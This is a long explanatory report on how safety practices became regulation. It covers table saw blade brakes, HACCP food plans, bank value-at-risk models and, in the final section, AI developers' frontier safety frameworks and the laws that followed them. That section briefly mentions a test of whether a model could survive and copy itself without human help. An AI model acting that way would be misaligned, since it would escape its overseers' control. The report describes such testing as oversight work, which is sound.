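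After the brake fires, the user needs a new brake cartridge, which costs about $95, and usually a new blade. SawStop estimates that this happens about once in nine years of use. Wet wood and aluminium can set off the brake by mistake, so users can switch the system off for such cuts.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the later of the two proposals, would have let a saw cut no more than 3.5 mm into an artificial finger moving at one metre per second. At that speed, the saw would have about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react. The limit comes from research by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private standards body, which found that cuts deeper than about 4 mm tend to need complicated treatment. In CPSC's tests, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm. SawStop also gave the agency records of more than 7,000 activations, none of which involved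 a severe injury.

SawStop estimated in 2012 that the extra parts would add $58 to the cost of a saw, while the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, expected an increase of $100 to $800. Manufacturers would also have to strengthen the frames of light saws and retool their factories. CPSC thought the cheapest saws, which then sold for less than $140, would cost $400 or more. SawStop's cheapest model cost $900.

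### What the injuries cost

CPSC estimated that doctors and hospitals treated 49,176 table saw blade injuries in 2017, at a total cost to society of $3.97 billion. About 9% of the injuries were amputations, which accounted for 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering, which the agency valued from jury awards, made up 69% of the total. An earlier CPSC estimate, for 2007 and 2008, had more injuries (67,300 a year) but a much lower cost ($2.36 billion). Inflation explains only part of the difference in cost, so the totals are rough.

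### Why nobody bought a licence

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the system in 1999 and began showing it to manufacturers the next year. *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (4th Cir. 2015), a federal appeals court ruling in a lawsuit SawStop brought, sets out the company's account of the talks. SawStop wanted a royalty of about 8% of the wholesale price. Ryobi agreed to start at 3%, but stopped replying after SawStop asked it to correct an ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker offered 1% and wanted SawStop to take on legal risks. By June 2002 all the talks had failed.

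SawStop alleged that the manufacturers organised a boycott at a Power Tool Institute meeting in October 2001 by agreeing that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would, supposedly because they feared lawsuits. If one manufacturer sold a safer saw, people injured by the others' saws could use it as evidence that those saws were defective, but if nobody sold one, the whole industry could argue that the idea was impractical. Liability law normally gives companies a reason to make their products safer, but here it may have given each company a reason to hope that its competitors would not.

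No court decided whether the manufacturers had boycotted SawStop. A former Ryobi engineer testified in 2010 that there had been a secret vote. The Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) describes a 2001 vote to pool test data and develop a rival finger-sensing system, but the judges ended the case because SawStop had sued years too late. Joint research is not in itself a boycott, and the manufacturers announced theirs in 2003. They also had doubts about SawStop's device because it was still untested in the market.

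Gass then tried to make the technology compulsory. In December 2002 he asked UL to add it to its voluntary standard for table saws, but the panel responsible refused. In April 2003 he and his colleagues petitioned CPSC for a federal rule. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004. UL held ballots on similar requirements in 2015 and 2016, with support from CPSC's staff, but both failed.

### Osorio v. One World

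In April 2005 Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor when his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw. His employer had bought the saw at Home Depot for $179. Osorio sued, and Gass testified that SawStop's system would have added less than $150 to the price. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It found him 35% at fault, but this did not reduce the award, because the jury also found that Ryobi had broken an implied promise that the saw was fit for ordinary use.

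Ryobi appealed, arguing that the verdict in effect condemned every cheap, portable table saw. The First Circuit disagreed in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). Osorio had proposed a specific alternative design, and the jury was entitled to balance its extra cost and weight against the danger. Like Learned Hand in the tug case, the court did not treat the industry's usual practice as decisive.

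The verdict still did not make the device an industry norm. Another jury could weigh the same evidence differently, and the $1.5 million award was less than the $2 million to $10 million that the Power Tool Institute said each manufacturer would have to spend on redesign and retooling. Many such verdicts might have made redesigning the saws less expensive than paying damages.

### The proposed rule

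CPSC granted the petition in 2006, took its first formal step towards a rule in 2011 and published its first full proposal in 2017. It compared the cost of the device with the injuries a saw causes over its lifetime. Injuries on bench saws, the small portable kind, cost about $2.2 billion a year. With 5.35 million of these saws in use, that is $411 per saw each year, or $3,503 over a ten-year life after discounting future costs at 3%. The agency assumed that the device would prevent 90% of this. The 2023 proposal gives these figures:

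| | Bench saws | Contractor saws | Cabinet saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Injury cost over the saw's life | $3,503 | $5,750 | $12,865 |
| Amount the device would prevent | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Cost of the rule per saw | $338–$1,210 | $531–$1,376 | $576–$1,276 |

CPSC estimated a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, even though it expected sales to fall by 17% to 50%. But its final calculation uses the full injury cost instead of 90% of it. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The value placed on pain and suffering makes a bigger difference. Without it, the benefit per bench saw falls to roughly $980, which is between the low and high estimates of the cost.

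### The manufacturers' case

By law, CPSC could issue the rule only if it found the industry's voluntary standard inadequate. Since 2010 that standard had required an improved blade guard and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that helps keep the saw from throwing wood back at the user. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that voluntary standards are working. One of CPSC's own studies seemed to support this, finding that injuries in 2017 were about seven times as likely on saws without the new guards.

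The injury records suggest otherwise. Emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in 2010 and about 30,000 in 2021, although by 2021 most saws in use had the new guards. If even half of those saws had been seven times safer, the injury rate should have fallen by more than 40%. A likely reason is that people take the guards off to see the blade or make certain cuts. CPSC examined 25 injuries on saws with the new design, and in 22 of them the guard was not in use. The agency had the stronger argument, but it acknowledged that the rule might not have had a net benefit if the guards worked as well as its study suggested.

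The objection about price was stronger. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most or all small manufacturers would leave the market. It had earlier suggested letting companies keep selling ordinary saws if they also sold one with the device. CPSC replied that many injuries would still happen under that approach. Hobbyists also warned that people who could not afford a new saw would keep an old one or use a more dangerous tool.

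Manufacturers also doubted that a light saw could survive the force of the brake. CPSC's staff fitted a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw with a reinforced frame and triggered the brake by remote control. The saw jumped about an inch and was undamaged. The test answered the doubt about strength, but the staff had not built a complete working system.

### The patents

The proposed rule was a performance standard, so in principle a manufacturer could meet it without using SawStop's design. Bosch tried this with a saw that used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table, which left the blade reusable. In CPSC's tests, it protected the artificial finger about as well as SawStop's saw did. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing or selling the saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. CPSC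 published its first proposal four months later.

In February 2024, SawStop responded to the charge of monopoly by promising to give the public a patent that opponents of the rule had called their main obstacle, but only once the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, also told CPSC that the company had a right to profit from its innovation, according to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*. That was a fair point, since SawStop had offered licences to its rivals more than twenty years earlier and built the saws itself when they refused.

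The offer did not settle the matter, because SawStop owned more than 100 patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024) points out that Howard told CPSC "We are not a gatekeeper", and that within three months SawStop sued the manufacturer Felder over three of its other patents. Felder's system, which was available only on saws costing more than $25,000, pulls the blade down before a hand reaches it. CPSC had cited it as evidence that competitors could develop their own technology. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) reports that several companies also told CPSC that SawStop had refused to license its technology to them.

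Unlike Volvo with its belt patent, SawStop stood to gain from a rule in much the same way as the innovator in Puller's model.

### The withdrawal

The commissioners had voted 3–1 in October 2023 to publish the second proposal, and by autumn 2024 CPSC listed the rule as at its final stage. After the agency's leadership changed, Feldman, by then acting chairman, announced in August 2025 that CPSC would drop the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* objects to rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition. CPSC formally withdrew the rule on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). To regulate blade injuries in future, it must publish a new proposal. States could still act, as Wisconsin did with lap belts, because no federal standard preempts their rules.

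### Which obstacle mattered most?

The device did not reach cheap saws because of its cost. CPSC estimated that it would more than double the price of the cheapest saws, even without royalties to SawStop. An 8% royalty on the wholesale price of a saw that sells for $400 would be less than $32.

But price does not explain why large manufacturers did not offer the device on their expensive saws. Cabinet saws cost up to $5,000, and the device would have added roughly $300 to $1,000. Carmakers, by contrast, had introduced stability control on luxury models first. SawStop sued both companies that CPSC identified as having brought a rival system to market.

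The manufacturers' reluctance, whether or not they had agreed on it, probably mattered most in 2001 and 2002, when SawStop was trying to sell licences and its patents didn't stop them from using the technology. After the talks failed, SawStop became a competitor and had a reason to keep the technology to itself.

The agency's legal limits mainly caused delay. CPSC had to make detailed findings about costs, competition and the voluntary standard, and it took its first formal step eight years after the petition. But it had drafted those findings by 2023, and no court struck the rule down. The delay left the decision to new leaders who opposed the rule.

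The patents were probably the greatest obstacle over the whole period. They kept Bosch's saw off the American market and gave opponents a good argument that the rule would put one company in control of its competitors. CPSC could not solve this problem because it has no power to license patents or control prices. SawStop could have solved it by committing to license all the relevant patents on reasonable terms. When commissioners asked Howard about this in 2024, he said the topic was "moot".

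## Company procedures made law: food hazard plans and bank risk models

Governments also copy companies' procedures. In 1973 the US government began requiring canners to prevent contamination by a method that Pillsbury, a flour and baking company, had developed for astronauts' food. It extended the method to raw meat in 1996. That year, banking regulators agreed to let banks use risk models like the one J.P. Morgan had published in 1994 to calculate how much capital they needed. These rules govern procedures, as do the laws that now require AI developers to follow safety frameworks. Pillsbury and J.P. Morgan both shared their methods, so patents were not an obstacle as they had been with table saws, but it was harder to tell whether a company that followed the procedure was actually safe.

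### Food for astronauts

Pillsbury joined the space programme in 1959. An astronaut with food poisoning could have endangered a mission, so NASA set strict limits on bacteria in food. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) reports that manufacturers had to test so much of the food that little remained to eat.

Testing is also a poor way to find rare contamination. Suppose one beef patty in 1,000 carries dangerous bacteria. A factory that tests 60 patties has only about a 6% chance of finding a contaminated one, because the chance that all 60 are clean is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%. It would have to test about 3,000 patties for a 95% chance, and it could not sell any of the patties it tested.

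NASA required the makers of its spacecraft to look for every point where a system could fail and control the risk there. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how Howard Bauman, a Pillsbury microbiologist, and Paul Lachance of NASA applied this idea to food. They looked for each step in production where a hazard could enter, decided how to control the hazard, and took frequent measurements there. The method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. Pillsbury began using it for its ordinary products after glass got into its farina, a cereal that many parents fed to infants.

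### A plan for one product

HACCP now has seven principles. *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises US food regulators, illustrates them with beef patties that a factory cooks and freezes.

| Principle | What the factory does |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Lists the bacteria that raw beef may carry, such as *Salmonella* and *E. coli* O157:H7 |
| Find the critical control points | Chooses cooking, the step that can kill them |
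| Set critical limits | Works out the oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness that will heat every patty to 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds |
| Monitor | Measures these things, continuously if possible |
| Correct failures | Holds back patties cooked outside the limits, decides what to do with them and fixes the cause |
| Verify | Has a supervisor check the monitoring, perhaps once a shift, and has somebody who did not write the plan review everything once a year |
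| Keep records | Has workers date and sign their measurements |

Belt speed determines how long a patty cooks. If the oven is 30 feet long and a patty needs three minutes in it, the belt can move at no more than 10 feet a minute. A worker who finds the belt moving at 12 feet a minute can hold back the patties immediately, while a laboratory test for bacteria would take far longer.

If the factory overlooks a hazard in the first step, its workers can follow the plan perfectly and still produce dangerous food. Plans also differ between factories. Another might measure the temperature inside the patties instead of controlling the belt and the oven, so an inspector has to judge whether each plan makes sense as well as whether workers follow it.

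### From canned soup to raw meat

Pillsbury presented HACCP at a national conference in 1971, with little immediate effect. That summer, canned soup caused a fatal outbreak of botulism, a poisoning by bacteria that can survive in underheated cans. The canners' trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations, and the FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. In September 1972, the inspectors spent 11 days in class and 10 days evaluating canning plants. The FDA published its rules for low-acid canned foods in 1973.

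The canning rule therefore came before HACCP was an industry norm. Other food companies, led by the canners, then adopted it. Stier and Sperber argue that it spread worldwide mainly as a voluntary programme. Sperber worked on HACCP at Pillsbury, so he may be inclined to credit companies. But an FDA official told NASA that all the major American producers had such systems, and required their suppliers to have them, long before a 2011 law extended similar requirements to most other foods the FDA regulates.

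The law on meat came after undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children in 1993. Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015) reports that 623 people were sickened, while the National Law Review reports 732. Federal inspectors at the time judged meat by sight, smell and touch, which cannot detect bacteria. According to NASA, the meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation to win back customers.

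In July 1996, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, issued the rule *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, which required every federally inspected meat and poultry plant to write and follow a HACCP plan. Plants with at least 500 employees had until January 1998 to comply, and the smallest had until January 2000. Many large plants already used HACCP. Writing a plan is mostly a fixed cost, the kind that Macedoni and Weinberger expect to favour large companies. Some commenters on the proposal said the rule would burden small plants too heavily.

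Besides requiring plans, FSIS made slaughterhouses test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of contamination with faeces, and had government staff test for *Salmonella*. The *Salmonella* limit was the national average before the rule, which for young chickens was 20% of carcasses. FSIS wrote that neither a plan nor a performance standard was "sufficient by itself". But it dropped a proposal to require an antimicrobial treatment in every slaughterhouse, after companies argued that they should choose their own controls.

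In 2001 a federal appeals court weakened the *Salmonella* standard. It ruled that the government could not shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat, just for failing the tests, because the bacteria might have been in the meat before the company bought it.

### Contamination and illness after 1996

*Salmonella* on chicken became less common soon after the rule took effect. In the first year, 69 of the 76 chicken plants with complete results met the standard, according to the USDA. Two FSIS researchers, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, later estimated that the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. It fell by another 13% by 2007, according to NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. Williams and Ebel also estimated that chicken caused about 190,000 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses in 2000 than in 1995. Food Safety News' *HACCP credited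 for reducing Salmonella cases from chicken* (2012) attributes this drop to the HACCP programme.

That credit is partly guesswork, because the researchers worked for the agency that wrote the rule and their illness figure comes from a model, not a count of patients. Plants also had to start following the plans and the *Salmonella* standard at the same time, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the plans achieved on their own. Ollinger and Bovay (2015) report no evidence of further improvement after 2000. Publicity may have helped reduce contamination, since chicken plants did better on *Salmonella* tests after FSIS threatened in 2006 to name those with poor results.

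*Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took from 2000 to 2018. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the trend varied between products and over time, and the cause could not be identified from the data.

It is even less clear that fewer people became ill. FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* (2022) reports that the number of chicken samples containing *Salmonella* fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, but the estimated rate of human infection had not changed in two decades. Part of the explanation may be that chicken causes only about 17% of foodborne *Salmonella* illness. Halving those cases would reduce the total by about 8%, which could be hard to detect. The test also showed only whether a bird carried any *Salmonella*,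 not how much or which type. Fewer than 100 of more than 2,500 types are associated with human illness, so a plant could improve its score without removing the types that make people ill.

FSIS says its policies on *E. coli* and *Listeria* did reduce illness substantially. In 1994 it had gone further than requiring plans by banning the sale of raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7. In 2024 it proposed to ban some raw chicken and turkey too, depending on the amount and type of *Salmonella* (CIDRAP, *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*). It withdrew that proposal in April 2025, saying it needed to consider the public's comments further (FSIS, 2025). The agency has instead started a voluntary pilot in which plants can measure *Salmonella* throughout their process or add control points to their plans, and may ask permission to test carcasses less often (The Poultry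 Site, *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants*, 2026).

### J.P. Morgan publishes its method

A bank that holds shares, bonds or currencies loses money when their prices fall. Value at risk expresses this risk as a single number, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely over a given period. If its one-day 99% value at risk is $2 million, it expects to lose more than $2 million on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. It could lose far more on those days.

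In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, its own method for calculating value at risk. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the bank released a fifty-page technical document and free data on roughly twenty markets. The calculation requires knowing how much each price tends to vary (its volatility) and how closely prices move together. The free data gave other banks a cheap way to start. FX Markets' *Market Hails Morgan Release Of Risk Management System* reported at the time that the release fitted well with proposals on risk disclosure that central bankers had just published.

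The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, agrees on standards that its members then write into their own countries' rules. In April 1995 it proposed capital requirements to cover losses from changes in market prices, according to the committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the final amendment of January 1996, banks could calculate the requirement with a standard formula or, under supervision, with their own models. American regulators issued a matching rule that September, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996).

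Regulators acted shortly after the launch of RiskMetrics, as *RiskGrades Technical Document* (2000) says, but J.P. Morgan deserves only part of the credit. Other large banks already used value at risk, and the Group of Thirty, an association of bankers and officials, had recommended it in 1993. The Basel Committee also chose different numbers from RiskMetrics, which normally used a 95% threshold over one day. The amendment used 99%, as O'Reilly's *The market risk amendment* notes, and a ten-day period, as Hall (1996) explains in *The amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risk*. RiskMetrics probably did more to spread a practice that regulators were already considering than to give them the idea.

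Regulators had a reasonable case for allowing banks to use their own models. A simple formula can ignore how one holding tends to gain when another loses, while a bank's own model can account for it. The bank has a reason to improve its model if better risk management reduces the capital it needs, but it also has a reason to prefer a model that underestimates its risks.

### Calculating the capital

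Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares with a daily volatility of 1%. If their daily changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the bank will lose more than 2.33 times that volatility on 1% of days. Its capital requirement is then:

one-day loss threshold = $100 million × 1% × 2.33 = $2.33 million

ten-day loss threshold = $2.33 million × √10 = about $7.4 million

capital = $7.4 million × 3 = about $22 million

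The calculation uses the square root of ten because it assumes that each day's change is independent of the others. Some rises and falls then cancel out, so the ten-day threshold is only about 3.16 times the one-day threshold. The full rule applied the multiplier to the bank's average value at risk over the previous 60 trading days, but used the latest figure without the multiplier if that was higher.

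The multiplier of three was a safety margin for errors in the model. It could rise to four if the model failed a check called backtesting, in which the bank compared its forecasts with its results over about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three losses above the threshold over that period. The multiplier normally began to rise at five such losses and reached four at ten. In the example, a multiplier of four would increase the capital requirement to about $29 million.

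### What value at risk leaves out

Value at risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold. A $100 million loan that has a 0.9% chance of becoming worthless and otherwise keeps its value has a 99% value at risk of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. It would still be zero if the bank lent the same borrower $200 million. If the bank instead made two $100 million loans to unrelated borrowers, the chance of losing at least one would be about 1.8%, and the value at risk would be $100 million. The measure can therefore make lending to one borrower look safer than dividing the same amount between two.

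Models based on recent prices also make a bank look safest when markets are calm. If the volatility of the shares in the example falls to 0.5%, the capital requirement falls to $11 million, and the bank can buy another $100 million of shares without raising more capital. If volatility then rises to 2%, the bank needs about $88 million of capital and may have to sell shares quickly, which pushes down the price and increases volatility further.

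Putting such a method into law makes this problem worse. When one bank sells because its model estimates a higher risk, banks with different methods may buy, but if regulation pushes every large bank towards the same kind of model, they may all need to sell at once. Economists at the London School of Economics warned the Basel Committee about this in 2001.

### The financial crisis and expected shortfall

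Markets were calm for several years before 2007, so models based on that period produced low estimates of risk. The Swiss bank UBS held large amounts of securities backed by American mortgages, many with the highest credit rating. UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that its model had relied on those ratings and on past prices that hardly moved, so the securities added little to the bank's value at risk. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on its American mortgage holdings in 2007. Its trading losses exceeded the daily threshold more than 20 times that year, but this backtesting showed that the model had failed only after the losses had occurred.

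The assumption that price moves follow a bell curve was also badly wrong. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations for several days in a row. On a bell curve, even one such day would be almost impossible in the lifetime of the universe.

Value at risk contributed to the crisis, along with bad mortgages and banks' excessive reliance on short-term borrowing. The capital rule let banks hold very little capital against some of the securities that later lost the most.

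In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second charge, based on value at risk in a past period of financial stress. In 2016 it decided to replace value at risk in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For the single $100 million loan, the bank loses everything in 0.9 of those 2.5 percentage points and nothing in the rest:

expected shortfall = (0.9 ÷ 2.5) × $100 million = $36 million

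Value at risk for the same loan was zero. For the shares in the earlier example, expected shortfall is $2.34 million a day, almost the same as value at risk, because a bell curve has few extreme losses. The new measure therefore matters most for holdings that are usually safe but occasionally lose a great deal. The 2016 standard also assumed that some holdings would take much longer than ten days to sell.

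Expected shortfall can still be badly wrong if the bank has no record of the kind of loss it is about to suffer. It is also harder to backtest than value at risk, because a bank sees few extreme losses to average. The committee therefore kept value at risk for backtesting.

J.P. Morgan could change its own model at any time, but changing the law took much longer. The Basel Committee set a 2019 deadline for the new standard, then moved it to 2023. The European Union, Britain and the United States all missed the second deadline, more than 15 years after the crisis had exposed the flaws in value at risk.

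### Who checked?

Supervisors had to approve a bank's model but relied on the bank for most of the data and the daily calculations. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found in a 2017 study that banks were more likely to underreport their trading risk when they were short of capital, which is when accurate figures matter most. Backtesting penalised a bank if its losses exceeded the model's estimates too often, but the penalty came later and could cost less than holding enough capital.

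A bank can lower its reported risk by changing its model. In January 2012 a new model at JPMorgan Chase, which by then included J.P. Morgan, cut the reported value at risk of the bank's chief investment office by about half, a US Senate investigation found the following year. Traders in that office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

Meat plants also write their own plans, and News21's *Space* reports that consumer advocates and some inspectors think this gives the industry too much power to regulate itself. But federal inspectors still examine every carcass and FSIS tests the meat, so the government can find contaminated meat even when a plant's records look perfect.

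Such warnings help only if somebody acts on them. In 2024, *Listeria* in deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia caused an outbreak that killed ten people. Inspectors had recorded dozens of violations at the plant in the year before the outbreak, including mould and insects. FSIS has since changed its oversight of *Listeria*, and the changes include more testing where shops slice and sell the meat, according to *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026).

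A food plant usually has many small failures to learn from, such as a warm refrigerator or a belt that runs too fast, and it can often hold back the affected food before anyone eats it. A bank's worst losses are much rarer, and they may hit many banks at once. If a ruinous loss has a 1% chance each year, a bank has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so even after a decade of good results, a supervisor has little evidence that the bank's model is safe.

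## AI developers' safety frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the biggest AI developers to write down how they will control their risks and then follow that plan, much as meat plants and banks do. Several developers had such plans, known as frontier safety frameworks, before the laws passed, and Anthropic published the first. The California and New York laws left out the most demanding part of Anthropic's framework, a promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

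### The first policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). "Scaling" meant making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. The policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic shared credit for the approach with Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit (now called METR) that tests AI models and was already developing the idea. It also mentioned proposals from governments.

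The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A level 1 model, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give some information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be much use. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half the tasks in a test of whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

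Before Anthropic trained a level 3 model, its security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that even a government could not do so cheaply. Before Anthropic released the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from it, and fail.

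Anthropic also had to detect danger before a model reached it. It planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power the model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic intended the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the danger point is 600 units, the warning comes at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing and tests again at 396, which is still only about two-thirds of the way to the danger point.

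If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume once it had the safeguards, or if the test turned out to have been too cautious. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

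Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results, and its board could change the rules. The company could also loosen them in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and in one subject had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe, and no outsider had the power to overrule that judgment. The new version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely.

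### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer instead of skipping safety work to keep up with each other. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a developer that wanted to build a more powerful model would first have to solve the safety problems, so its commercial ambitions would motivate safety research. In a later account of its reasoning, the company says it also hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform new laws (Anthropic, 2026).

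OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both followed its own framework "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months later.

Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Meta published its framework just before the Paris summit. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, which makes 12 in all, compared with the 20 that signed the Seoul commitments.

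Publishing a safety framework had therefore become an industry norm among the leading American developers before any law required it. The promise to stop was also common in writing, but it was much less established in practice. Publishing a document is easy, and a company can point to it as soon as it is finished. Nobody could tell whether a company would keep its promise to stop until it had a dangerous model, inadequate safeguards and competitors close behind.

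### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature tried to go further than the companies by passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Like Anthropic's policy, it required a developer to write a safety plan and follow it. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely and get a yearly outside audit, and the bill banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat violations. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got some of the changes it wanted and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

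Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. An expert group he had asked for advice published its final report in June 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to include its findings. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

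California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators, and must cover the risks of the company's own use of its models. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

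Smaller developers that train such a model have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about it and, like large developers, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also bars retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety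 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to use much of California's text but keep some of New York's provisions. The final law drops the ban and cuts the fines to a tenth of the original amounts. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

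The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that don't sign it have to show that they comply in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

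| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Normally more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | All developers of such models |
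| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

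For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine per violation is $1 million (0.01% of revenue) in California and $300 million (3%) in the EU. California's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no civil penalty under the state's law. California has not yet published figures on how many incidents companies have reported, because its first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

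### From promises to duties

The next table compares what Anthropic promised in 2023 with what developers must now do. New York's duties are close to California's.

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | California's law | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Defined for level 3, with level 4 to follow | Company explains how it defines them | Company defines measurable levels of risk |
| Testing | After each fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Company follows its own plan and publishes a summary at release | Company tests throughout development and before release |
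| Safeguards | A set list for each level | Company chooses them | Company chooses most of them, but must protect the weights from outside attackers and insiders |
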